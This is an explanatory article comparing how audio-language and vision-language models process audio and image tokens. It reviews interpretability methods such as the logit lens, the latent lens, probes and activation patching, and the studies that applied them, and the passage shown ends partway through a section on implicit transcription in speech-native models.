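# How audio-language models read audio tokens compared with image tokens

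## What are audio tokens and image tokens, and how can one look inside a model that reads them?

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound as well as text. Given a recording and a written question, it writes an answer. Vision-language models do the same with pictures. Both are built on ordinary language models, which process a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position. In text, each vector stands for a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sound and pictures don't come in ready-made pieces, so engineers divide them up. In the model's input sequence, an audio token is one vector, or one discrete unit, that stands for a short slice of sound, and an image token is one vector that stands for a patch of a picture.

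Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes between its input and its answer. They developed most of their methods on text, then applied them to images and, more recently, to audio. Comparing the results takes care because audio tokens and image tokens can hold different information, and because two studies may measure differently even when they name the same method.

### Ten seconds of speech and one picture

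A ten-second recording of speech, at the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second, starts out as 160,000 numbers. *FireRedAudio* (2026), which presents an audio-language model of the same name, describes a typical way to turn them into audio tokens. The first step computes a log-Mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band, with 100 rows a second, or 1,000 rows in all. An audio encoder, a neural network initialized with the weights of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, then halves the rate to 50 vectors a second and lets those vectors exchange information within windows of up to 30 seconds. Finally, a projector (also called an "adapter" or "connector") reduces the sequence to 12.5 vectors a second and maps each one into the space of the language model's text-token vectors. The result is 125 audio tokens, each covering 80 milliseconds.

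Other models keep more tokens. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, report a range of 750 to 1,500 tokens per minute of speech, so the same clip would take 125 to 250. Text takes far fewer tokens. When they gave spoken passages of at most 90 seconds to Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that takes text, sound, images and video, the median passage took 1,170 audio tokens, while the same words took 318 tokens as text.

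Images go through a similar process, in which a vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model used in many interpretability studies, always produces 576 image tokens, as Yu and Lee (2025) note in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*. This matches a 336-pixel square cut into 14-pixel patches, 24 across and 24 down. Its successor LLaVA-Next uses about four times as many tokens, and Qwen2-VL varies the count with the picture's resolution. In Qwen3-Omni, the median picture from MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, takes 286 tokens, about as many as 22 seconds of speech.

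The last step joins the pieces. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set it out for pictures. With $m$ patches and $n$ text tokens, the language model receives

$$\big(\mathrm{proj}(v_1),\ \mathrm{proj}(v_2),\ \ldots,\ \mathrm{proj}(v_m),\ t_1,\ t_2,\ \ldots,\ t_n\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, proj is the projector, and the $t$'s are the text vectors. For sound, read "slice" for "patch". The projector can be tiny. In the models that Krojer and colleagues built for their main experiments it was a three-layer network, and it was the only part they trained. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen, and the result could still caption pictures.

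### Three ways to build the model

The route above belongs to an *audio-augmented* model: a pretrained text language model that receives sound through an added encoder and projector. Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox, Voxtral and Phi-4-multimodal all work this way. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, a survey of the field, point out that the continuous vectors in such models preserve fine acoustic detail, which helps understanding, but fit badly with a system that generates one discrete token at a time. (The correspondence between token and time slice isn't universal either. DiVA, which attaches Whisper to a frozen Llama-3, always emits 448 vectors however long the clip is, and they have no time order.)

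By contrast, a *speech-native* model trains on sequences that contain speech units from its own vocabulary, and it can continue them. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) describes the usual method. A self-supervised speech model turns the audio into vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite inventory, and the entry's number becomes a token like any other. The models in the paper learn from sentences that switch between text and speech. For example, "the monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next words as speech units, and "tree" as text again. The only training objective is to predict the next token. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends the approach to images, representing both images and audio as discrete codes that pass through the same embedding layer as text and also serve as prediction targets.

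*Encoder-free* models drop the separate encoder and keep the vectors continuous. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet carried this design over from vision to audio. Since then, *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) has fed spectrogram patches into a language model through a single linear projection, and Google has released Gemma 4 12B. Google says in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* that it removed the audio encoder entirely to reduce delay and memory use. The model uses one linear projection to turn every 640 raw samples (40 milliseconds) into a token, so the ten-second clip becomes 250 tokens. It handles images similarly, in patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, is another large open model of this type.

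Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, argue that the early layers of a model without a separate encoder take over the encoder's work. They ran 1,000 recorded utterances through Gemma 4 12B with a neutral text and a plain gradient image, then swapped in a transcription prompt, an emotion prompt or a real photograph, and measured how similar the audio representations remained. The similarity score (centered kernel alignment, where 1 means the same geometry) stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48 and then fell gradually. Up to that depth, the model processes sound much as a separate encoder would, and the rest of the prompt has little effect.

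Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, find a compatible order in the same model, with pitch becoming easy to read out at layer 4 and the identity of the speech sound at layer 11. Harwath and colleagues, who used a different similarity measure and the instruction-tuned version of the model, put the peak for speech sounds at layer 8. The two results agree on the order but differ by three layers for speech sounds, which gives a fair idea of how far to trust any single layer number.

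This matters when comparing models by depth, because layer 5 of Qwen2-Audio receives sound that has already passed through a whole encoder, while layer 5 of Gemma 4 12B is still processing phonetic information.

### Layers, hidden states and causal order

A language model is a stack of layers. Qwen3-Omni and Gemma 4 12B each have 48. After each layer, the model holds one vector per position, called the hidden state and written $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to that vector in two steps. In the attention step, position $q$ gathers information from other positions, weighting position $i$ by $a(q,i)$. The weights from $q$ sum to 1. Then a small network processes each position separately.

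Attention in these models is causal, meaning that $a(q,i) = 0$ whenever $i$ comes after $q$. The recording or picture usually comes before the question in the prompt, so nothing in the question can affect the audio or image positions at any layer. Whatever a researcher reads there would be the same for every question about that clip or picture. Park and colleagues rely on this to score audio tokens before a question has arrived. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, use it to show that if an answer word appears at an audio position in Qwen3-Omni, the model can't have copied it from the multiple-choice options later in the prompt.

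The guarantee doesn't always hold, though. A system prompt or an earlier turn of the conversation comes before the audio and can influence how the model reads it. Some models, as Wang and colleagues describe, choose among several encoders according to the prompt, so the question affects the audio tokens before the language model runs. Gemma 4 12B reverses the usual layout and puts text first, then images, then audio, so its audio positions can draw on both the question and the picture. For this reason, Rahul and colleagues gave the model no text.

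The position a study reads also matters. Yu and Lee want to know how the wording of a question changes the model's hidden state, so they read that state at the last position of the prompt, after the image and the question. The wording could not affect the hidden state at an image position that comes before the question.

### Reading a hidden state

Three tools translate hidden states into something a person can interpret.

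The **logit lens** takes a hidden state from partway up the stack and applies the step that normally comes only after the last layer:

$$p^{(\ell)}(x \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)_x$$

Here $W_{\text{out}}$ is the model's output matrix, with one row per vocabulary item, and Norm is its final normalization. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

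A toy model shows how this works. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the hidden state three numbers, and leave the normalization out. At one audio position the state after layer 5 is (0.5, 0.5, 3), and after layer 15 it is (0.2, 1.4, 3). Multiply each state by each word's row, add up, and apply the softmax:

| Word | Row of the output matrix | Score, layer 5 | Probability | Score, layer 15 | Probability |
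|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (2, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 33% | 0.4 | 7% |
| train | (0, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 33% | 2.8 | 72% |
| the | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 33% | 1.6 | 22% |

The lens shows no preference at layer 5, but by layer 15 its top word is "train". Doubling every number in the layer-15 state would raise the probability of "train" to 91% without changing what the state encodes, but the normalization in the real formula removes that effect. Confidence still drifts somewhat from layer to layer, so Fan and colleagues report a word's rank among the 152,064 items in Qwen3-Omni's vocabulary instead of its probability.

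The third number in the toy state is 3 at both layers. If it encodes the pitch of the speaker's voice, the lens gives the same reading for a high voice and a low one, because every row of the output matrix has a zero in that place. The real logit lens also detects only what lines up with the output matrix, one word-piece at a time. It tends to work best in late layers, where states are already close to output form. A blank reading therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

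Positive readings need checking too. A typical clip gives thousands of combinations of layer and position in Qwen3-Omni, so a researcher who searches all of them for a word will sometimes find it by chance. Sternberg and colleagues count a spoken word as found if it appears among the top candidates at any of its positions in any layer up to the current one, so they compare the result with the same search for 20 other words of similar frequency. Fan and colleagues keep the written text identical and replace the recording with a mismatched clip or silence.

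The **latent lens**, which Krojer and colleagues introduced, compares a hidden state with other hidden states. One runs a large body of text through the same language model, stores the state of every token as a set $R$, and looks for the stored states that point in the most similar direction:

$$\text{nearest}(h) = \underset{r \in R}{\arg\max}\; \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

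In practice, one takes the five or ten nearest states and uses the words they came from as the description. The comparison is no longer restricted to the output matrix, and each match comes with its surrounding sentence. But every vector has a nearest neighbor, however distant, and the available neighbors depend on the choice of text.

The image and speech versions also differ more than the shared name suggests. Krojer and colleagues stored individual word occurrences from 2.99 million image captions at eight layers, and let an image token match text from any of those layers. They then asked GPT-5 whether the top five words fitted that region of the image. Its verdicts showed substantial but far from perfect agreement with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.68). Sternberg and colleagues averaged all occurrences of a word into a single vector per layer, matched only within the same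 layer, and counted a hit only when the matched word was the one spoken. Percentages from the two procedures are therefore not on the same scale.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that one trains on hidden states to predict a label $y$, such as a word, a dog breed or a speaker's sex:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum \log f_y(h)$$

The researcher adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the loss $\mathcal{L}$ small while keeping the model frozen. In the toy example, a probe with weight only on the third number would recover pitch perfectly. This makes probes useful for sound, since much of what a voice conveys has no obvious word attached. Rahul and colleagues report that the share of variance in pitch that a probe explains in Gemma 4 12B rises from zero at the input to 0.93 at layer 4.

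Because a probe is trained, it may, with enough examples, learn patterns that nothing in the model responds to, or quirks of the data set. Rahul and colleagues guard against this by training a second copy of each probe on shuffled labels, at every layer, and by testing on speakers who weren't in the probe's training data. A lens needs no training, so it can't learn a false mapping in this way. Some studies use both methods. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) does so to examine how much of the transcript the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio contain.

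### Testing whether the model uses it

A probe can read pitch without error from the toy model's third number. But if no later layer uses that number, changing it from 3 to −3 doesn't change the answer. As Fan and colleagues write, "Decodability need not mean use", and Rahul and colleagues present their whole map of Gemma as descriptive for the same reason. To show that a model uses the information, one has to change something inside the model and check whether the output changes.

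**Attention knockout** cuts connections. The researcher chooses which positions may no longer attend to which others, at which layers, and the model runs with new weights:

$$\tilde a(q,i) = \frac{a(q,i)\,m(q,i)}{\sum_j a(q,j)\,m(q,j)}$$

where $m$ is 0 for a blocked pair and 1 otherwise. If the answer position gave 50% of its attention to the question, 30% to the system prompt and 20% to the audio, blocking the audio leaves 62.5%, 37.5% and nothing. The measure is how far the probability of the original answer falls.

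A large fall means that the model needed that connection at those layers. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the model may still depend on the sound. Information from the sound may have moved into the question positions at earlier layers, and the answer position can get it from there without the blocked connection. Knockout can also hurt performance for unrelated reasons, because it raises the remaining attention weights and may cut off an attention sink (a token that receives much attention but passes on comparatively little information).

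**Activation patching** transplants hidden states. One runs the model twice, once on the real input and once on a corrupted one, copies states from the first run into the second at chosen layers and positions, and lets the second run finish:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer. If it is 0.8 on the real input, 0.2 on the corrupted one and 0.65 after the transplant, the copied states have restored three quarters of the difference. Fan and colleagues pick clips that Qwen3-Omni answers correctly with the sound and wrongly once they zero the spectrogram, then copy the audio positions over one band of layers at a time. A success shows that those states carry enough to bring the answer back. It doesn't show that they are the only route, and the result can depend on what one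 chose as the corrupted input: silence and somebody else's recording are different baselines. (Back-patching, a relative, copies states from a later layer into an earlier one so that the layers between process them again.)

An intervention by Harwath and colleagues revealed an effect that they would have missed by examining only the audio and image tokens. They took 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording, ran the text, picture and sound through the model separately up to some layer, and joined them there. In Gemma 4 12B, joining at any layer up to 12 left accuracy near its normal 40.4%, while joining later lowered it to 25%, the level of guessing. This matched their similarity scores. In Inkling-Small, the audio and image states hardly changed with context at almost any depth, so joining late should have been harmless, but accuracy fell from 43.8% to about 37%. They attribute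 the drop to the boundary tokens, the markers between the segments, which did change after layer 12. They conclude that this model keeps most of its cross-modal information in those tokens.

### Three differences between sound and pictures

Audio tokens follow the order of the sound in time, so causal attention runs in the same direction as the events. Image patches are ordered by convention, usually row by row, and inside the language model this order alone stops a patch at the top left from drawing on one at the bottom right. A spoken word also spans several tokens, and Sternberg and colleagues note that the strongest trace of it need not be at a fixed position among them. They therefore use the best position within each word, which makes the model look somewhat better than a test of single tokens would.

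Claims about speech are easier to check than claims about other sounds or pictures, because speech has a correct transcript that a decoded word either matches or doesn't. A dog's bark, a piano chord or a patch of sky has no transcript, so a human or an AI judge has to decide what counts as a match. A model can also turn speech into words and carry on as if it had received text, which it can't do with a photograph. The nearest visual equivalent to speech is a picture of a written page, so for a fair comparison Park and colleagues use the same passage once as speech and once as a rendered page.

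In an audio-augmented model, the encoder has already mixed information across time before the language model starts. With 30-second windows, any of the 125 tokens from the ten-second clip may hold traces of the whole clip, including later sounds, even though the language model itself is causal. Vision encoders also mix information across the image. In the work of Krojer and colleagues, GPT-5's categories for judging words include one for those that describe something elsewhere in the image. So a word decoded at one position may not describe the 80 milliseconds, or the patch, that the token nominally stands for. In Gemma 4 12B, each token starts from its own 40 milliseconds and can only draw on earlier positions, so a decoded word has to come from that slice, from what preceded it, or from the model's guess about what comes next.

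## What do audio tokens and image tokens say when they are decoded into words?

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues applied the logit lens at the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni. They report that words describing a recording become readable in the middle layers, before the model has written anything. If so, a researcher could follow part of what the model works out from a sound without asking it to explain itself. The study resembles work on image tokens that goes back to 2024, although the two differ in what they count as readable. (*AudioLens* (2025) had already used the logit lens on audio-language models, but at text positions.)

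### Same question, different sound

The main test uses 140 questions from MMAU, a multiple-choice benchmark about recordings, with 83 sound clips and 57 speech clips. For each of the four printed options, Fan and colleagues look up the rank of its first token in the lens output at every audio position and every layer in a band. The option whose first token reaches the best rank at any of these points counts as the prediction. The score doesn't use the model's written answer.

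They swap the real clip for a mismatched one from the same category, or for silence. The right answers are unevenly spread over the four option slots, so always choosing the most common slot would score about 46%. To correct for this, they compute accuracy separately for each slot and average the results, so guessing would score 25%. They took the boundaries of the three bands from earlier work on text models before looking at their audio data.

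| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence | Real minus silence | Real minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (below 35% of depth) | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Middle (35–80%, layers 17–38) | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Late (above 80%) | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% | 14.2 | 22.6 |

In the middle band, the real clip gives 40.0% and silence gives 21.8%, which is no better than guessing. A gap that large would arise by chance about five times in 100,000. The gap first appears at roughly 12% of depth and is significant at 37 of the 49 depths tested. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model with a different internal design, also shows a small early gap and a large middle one.

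The table gives weaker support to the idea that the middle layers are special. The score with real sound hardly changes between the early and middle bands, and its gap over silence widens because the silence score drops by 16 points. The gap over the mismatched clip is largest in the late layers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the middle band is where the sound separates most cleanly from the silent baseline. The mismatched clip is arguably the fairer baseline, because a best-of-many score benefits from more audio positions. The mismatched clip has nearly as many as the real one (43.6 against 47.9 on average), while silence has fewer. The middle-band gap over mismatched sound is still significant (p = 0.015), but with 140 clips any single score near 40% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

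Fan and colleagues attribute the readout's correct answers without sound to a "text prior" over the printed options. That name is misleading at audio positions, which come before the options and can't draw on them. The correct answers there come from the lens's standing preference for some words over others. Suppose that silent positions always rank "music" 900th in the vocabulary, "rain" 4,000th and "whip" 30,000th. The method will then pick "music" whenever it is among the options. If the benchmark's right answers happen to be more common words than its wrong ones, silence will score above 25% even though the model has used none of the question. Something like this probably explains the 38.0% in the early layers. The swap is still a useful control because the same preference should affect the real clip too. But it can't show how much the model relies on the written options, because the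 model could only do so at positions after them.

The readout is also usually weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. The middle band has about 1,000 combinations of layer and position per clip. With the real clip, the median of the right answer's best rank across them is 2,297 among 152,064 vocabulary items, compared with 5,040 for the mismatched clip and 26,241 for silence. On half of the real clips, the answer's first token never reaches the top 2,000. The concept might still appear in another form, such as a plural or a Chinese word, but someone reading the top words without knowing the options would often miss the answer.

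### The Nixon clip

The most striking example is a recording with the question of which president had to resign. At neighboring audio positions, the lens ranks "water" and "gate" first in the whole vocabulary. "Scandal" ranks first from the earliest layers. "President" and "Nixon" reach first place around the boundary between the early and middle bands, and a Chinese word for president persists in the middle band. Qwen3-Omni produces almost nothing when asked to transcribe the clip. When asked to describe it, the model mentions a president and politicians but neither Watergate nor Nixon. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model infers the event and then the person without writing down either step.

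A simpler explanation for part of this is that a speaker on the recording says "Watergate" and the model turns speech into text internally, as Sternberg and colleagues find in speech-native models. We would then expect "Water" followed by "gate" at neighboring positions. The failed transcription and the vague description both come from the same model, so they are weak evidence that nobody says the word. Fan and colleagues concede that a failed transcription can't rule out that someone does. A careful human transcript might rule it out.

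"Nixon" also can't appear at an audio position as a step toward answering the question, because the question comes later in the prompt. The recording may well trigger the association from Watergate to Nixon whatever the question is. "Scandal" ranks first in layers where Fan and colleagues consider the lens noisy, and where sound does not yet have a clear effect in their test on 140 clips.

This is also the only clip in which the readout at audio positions includes the name that answers the question. In a clip about the Kennedy assassination, where the answer is Dallas, the model's transcript contains "the assassination of President John F.", but "Dallas" appears in the lens readout only at the printed option. Fan and colleagues call this a partial case. They also list seven clips chosen to illustrate the range, including a roar that reads as "lions" at layer 19 and a whip crack that reads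 as the Chinese word for whip at layer 32.

A check with unrelated words suggests that such readings aren't pure chance. Across ten clips, the right concept fills between 1% and 34% of the layer-position combinations in the middle band, while ten unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella" fill 0.12%. The exception is "trumpet" on the whip clip, at 1.3%, perhaps because the crack sounds a little like brass. Related words also appear, such as the Chinese word for skiing on a clip of a rolling skateboard. It appears several layers after "skateboard", never reaches first place and then fades.

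Only 4% to 30% of a clip's audio positions carry the concept in the middle band (5 of 34 on the Kennedy clip, for example), and a randomly chosen position often decodes to noise. Fan and colleagues use the best position because averaging across positions would dilute the signal.

### Chinese words and missing words

Fan and colleagues also tallied the top word in 863,770 combinations of layer and position from 948 clips, counting only real words. English made up 52.6% and Chinese 38.5%, although the inputs were in English. On one music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. They take this as a sign that the model represents concepts independently of any language, which is close to the semantic hub hypothesis. As a control, they show that the Chinese word for music ranked first on 30% of music clips and on 6% of 610 other clips. Chinese words for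 bird were even more strongly linked to birdsong.

The control works for those words, but it doesn't explain the 38.5%. Most positions carry no recognizable concept, so much of that figure probably comes from noise, and the Qwen models were trained on a lot of Chinese text. Image tokens also decode into both unrelated and relevant foreign words. Krojer and colleagues note that the logit lens often returns unrelated Chinese words for image patches, along with punctuation and word fragments. But in a picture that includes a date, LLaVA-1.5 produced the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month".

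Sound can also carry information that a description leaves out. Fan and colleagues ran clips through a model twice, once as audio and once as the model's own written caption, which omits emotion. When the model hears a roar, the audio decodes to "lion" and the model answers correctly. When it gets the caption instead, the concept is nearly absent and the model answers "wolf". On 27 clips where the two runs disagreed, the right speaker role appeared in 88.9% of the audio runs and 70.4% of the caption runs, a difference of five clips. The evidence from the model's answers is stronger. On 1,000 benchmark questions, the model scored 7.6 points higher with the audio than with the caption, and 11.1 points higher on the questions about sounds.

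They also traced 73 clips that the model answered correctly from the audio but wrongly from the caption. In 46 of them, the wrong concept took over within the early band of the caption run, and later layers usually didn't correct it. For 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in writing but wrongly in speech, the answer concept appeared in the middle layers of 83% of the written runs and 62% of the spoken ones. Some gap was to be expected, since they chose questions that the model had got wrong in speech.

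### Patching and deleting layers

Two interventions test whether the model uses the information at the audio positions. In the first, activation patching, Fan and colleagues patched those positions on ten clips. Patching the early band restored the right answer on all ten clips, the middle band on nine and the late band on none. The patches recovered 95.7%, 89.1% and 4.8% of the score gap between right and wrong answers, respectively.

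The most informative result is that patching the audio positions in the last fifth of the layers restored none of the ten answers, though this is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four. The patch presumably comes too late because the needed information has already moved to later positions. Copying the middle-layer states of the text positions, which have already attended to the audio, also restored 9 of 10 answers, which is consistent with this explanation. The success of the early patch is less surprising, since it nearly restores the model's original input.

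None of this shows that the decoded words affect the answer, because each transplant copies whole vectors, including acoustic detail that the lens can't decode. Testing this would require removing only the part of the state that decodes to "Watergate" and checking whether the answer changes.

For the second intervention, Fan and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and measured accuracy over 40 clips. Skipping layer 0 lowered accuracy by 65 points. Skipping any one interior layer lowered it by at most 10 points, and the average drop was close to zero. On the Kennedy clip, skipping layer 0 or 1 kept "assassination" from forming at the audio positions, and skipping layer 47, the last, stopped the model from giving a valid answer. No single deletion removed the answer concept. They conclude that the model takes in sound in its lowest layers, delivers the answer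 in its highest layers and spreads recall over the layers between. But layer 0 also processes the question and the options, so part of the 65-point drop may reflect damage to reading in general. Skipping layer 0 on text-only questions would help to separate that damage from the loss of audio input.

### Image tokens under the logit lens

Two years earlier, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, had used the logit lens on LLaVA-1.5. They were surprised that it worked, because nobody had trained the model to predict a next token at image positions. In 170 photographs with a fairly large labeled object, they measured the share of the object's patches that had the object's name as their top word. At the best layer for each image, this share averaged 23.7%, and the best layer was on average 25.7 of 33. For Qwen2-VL-2B,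 the share was 6.5% and the best layer was 25.1 of 29. Some decoded words were more specific than the label, such as "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross" for patches on a patterned sweater.

More recent work on LLaVA finds the same order. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens sampled from a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Late layers aren't always readable, though. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) decodes image patches at layers 26 to 28 and often gets commas, articles and prepositions. After removing a component that the states share with text in general, it gets words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" from the same patches.

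Audio tokens give a similar result when judged by a similar criterion. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, took the top word at each audio position in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and found that meaningful words emerge mainly in the last five layers. Words for sound sources, such as "drill" and "horse", appear more consistently than words for actions, such as "neighing", and words for qualities, such as "rock music", are rare.

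This seems to contradict the middle-layer account of Fan and colleagues because the studies measure different things. Selvakumar and colleagues, like Neo and colleagues, look only at the top word. Fan and colleagues' score also rises when the right option moves from 26,000th place to 2,000th, which can happen long before it reaches first. With real sound, their score is highest in the late band of layers. In seven clips, the right option reaches first place earlier, between layers 17 and 33 of 48, but they picked those clips as good examples. So the logit lens results give little reason to think that sound becomes readable at a different depth from images.

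### A different lens

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that the logit lens can't separate the meaning an image token has when it enters the language model from the meaning the model's layers add. A word that appears at layer 25 could come from either. The latent lens helps because it compares image states with text states from inside the model, at any depth.

Krojer and colleagues tested both lenses on 15 vision-language models. On average across models and layers, 24% of image tokens were interpretable with the logit lens and 68% with the latent lens. The logit lens did poorly in the early layers and much better near the end, reaching 60–80% in models built on the language model OLMo. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the latent lens stayed mostly between 60% and 85% from the input onward. Its results varied more in existing models, from 86% for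 Molmo-7B to 33–35% for two larger ones.

The judge also accepts some matches by chance. It still rated about 12% of tokens interpretable after 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little. The share of interpretable tokens also depends on the training task, and it fell by 34 points when Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to help say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture.

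They also found that image tokens at the input resemble text states from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16, more than they resemble word vectors. In the models with a frozen language model, image states then change little. Their cosine similarity to their own input often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while that of text states often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. In those models, words appear late under the logit lens mostly because of the lens itself. This explanation doesn't carry over to Qwen2-VL, whose training also adjusted the language model, because the similarity of its image states to their input drops from 0.96 to 0.10.

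In the late layers, the logit lens may show a guess about the next word instead of the token's content. In a picture of written text, Krojer and colleagues found a patch that the latent lens matched to "couch" and the logit lens matched to "potato".

Fan and colleagues found sparse readings using only the logit lens. They expect a better tool to find more, and the image results suggest that the difference could be large. Until somebody applies the latent lens to the same kinds of recordings, the 4–30% is best read as a figure for the logit lens only.

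| Study | Tokens and model | What counts as a hit | Share | Where words appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Audio, Qwen3-Omni | The concept appears at the position in the middle band | 4–30% of a clip's positions | Sound affects ranks from about 12% of depth |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Top word describes the sound | No share of positions | Mostly the last five layers |
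| Neo and colleagues | Image, LLaVA-1.5 | Top word is the object's name | 23.7% of the object's patches | Layer 25.7 of 33 |
| Neo and colleagues | Image, Qwen2-VL-2B | Top word is the object's name | 6.5% | Layer 25.1 of 29 |
| Krojer and colleagues, logit lens | Image, 15 models | A judge accepts one of five words | 24% of sampled patches | Mostly late layers |
| Krojer and colleagues, latent lens | Image, 15 models | A judge accepts one of five words | 68% of sampled patches | All layers, including the input |

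The two shares aren't directly comparable. Neo and colleagues divide by the number of patches that cover the object, while Fan and colleagues divide by the number of positions in the whole clip, including any where the sound isn't present. On the other hand, a position in Qwen3-Omni can match at any of 22 layers, while a patch in LLaVA-1.5 has to match at one layer, which is the same for the whole image.

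### Does a token describe its own patch or moment?

In LLaVA-1.5, information about an object in an image is mostly in the tokens at the object's location and immediately around it. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens with an average token and checked whether the model still mentioned the object when describing the picture. Replacing only the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, removed 33% of the correct mentions. Also replacing the tokens immediately around it, for 33.4 in all, removed 72%, while replacing 40 random tokens removed 2%.

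Among the words decoded from image tokens that the judge accepted as matches for Krojer and colleagues, about 65–75% name something visible in the marked region, and about 11–16% name something elsewhere in the picture. The region is a little generous because it includes the token's eight neighbors. Neo and colleagues also found numbers, possibly a count, at background patches in a picture of apples. The numbers remained after they replaced those tokens, which suggests that the language model had produced them from other parts of the input.

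Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for sound in *From Semantics to Readout*. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni when a named event occurs in clips of about ten seconds, in which annotators had marked the start and end of each sound event. At each audio position, they measured how similar the hidden state was to the model's text states for the event's name. This is much like the latent lens, except that the target word is given in advance. They then compared the 20 most similar positions with the marked times, and also trained linear probes to tell positions inside the marked times from positions outside.

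The probes scored only slightly above chance before any fine-tuning. The average event covers 4.75 seconds, nearly half of the clip, so a random position has almost a 50% chance of falling inside the marked time. The similarity test can therefore detect only a rough match between a token and its moment in the clip.

Fine-tuning the language model on this task, with the audio encoder and projector frozen, raised the overlap between predicted and true times from 0.37 to 0.68, but the positions most similar to the event's name stayed at similar times in the clip. Ma and colleagues inserted single audio states into a text prompt that asks the model to name a sound, and scored how much closer to the event the answer came than with no insertion. In the example they show, few positions were readable before fine-tuning and many were afterwards. Inserting states from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned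 later layers raised the score by 0.093 on average for layers 1 to 10, while inserting fine-tuned states into the original later layers didn't raise it at all. The event information was already at the audio positions, and fine-tuning mainly made later layers better at expressing it. When few positions are readable, the cause may therefore be later layers that express the information poorly as much as positions that lack it.

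Ma and colleagues also ran a rough counterpart to the object-removal test. In the fine-tuned model, they erased what layer 16 adds at the audio positions inside the time window that the model predicts. The predicted times became clearly worse in 39% of cases, against 13% when they erased the same number of random positions. This ties the answer to particular moments in the clip, although these are the moments the model predicted, and the sound did not always occur then.

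## Do models turn speech into text internally?

Because speech has a transcript, researchers can test whether a model converts it into text internally and then processes that text as if someone had typed it. There is good evidence for the first step, since written words appear in the hidden states of several models not trained to transcribe. It is much harder to show that the models then rely on those words.

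### Speech-native models

Sternberg and colleagues call it *implicit transcription* when a spoken word's written form appears at speech positions in a model that was not trained to transcribe. Their main example is SIMS-Llama3.2-3B, made by further training the text model Llama 3.2 on a mixture of text, speech units and sentences that switch between the two. Its vocabulary has 500 speech units and far more text tokens.

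Sternberg and colleagues first checked whether the logit lens favors text or speech tokens at speech positions. At each layer they added up the probability on all text tokens, did the same for all speech tokens, and kept the highest total of each kind within a word. Speech tokens dominate in layers 0 to 2, text tokens from layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28, where the model has to produce the next speech unit. The pattern stayed the same when they counted only the 200 most probable tokens, which suggests that text tokens don't dominate the middle layers simply because there are more of them. When the input is written text, the probability stays on text tokens throughout.

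A shift toward text tokens doesn't show that they are the right ones. For that, they measured cumulative Recall@k:

$$\text{Recall@}k(L) = \frac{\#\{\text{spoken words whose text token reaches the top } k \text{ at any of their positions in any layer} \le L\}}{\#\{\text{spoken words}\}}$$

Suppose "kingdom" covers six speech tokens, and its text token first enters the top ten in layer 14, where it ranks fourth at the fifth speech token. The word then counts toward Recall@10 from layer 14 onward, even if the text token drops out of the top ten in layer 15, so the score never falls with depth. The word counts toward Recall@1 only if its text token ranks first at one of the six speech tokens in some layer.

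The measure searches 168 lists of ten candidates, one for each combination of six positions and 28 layers, so a common word may appear in one of them by chance. The matched-frequency control estimates how often that happens by running the same search for 20 equally common words.

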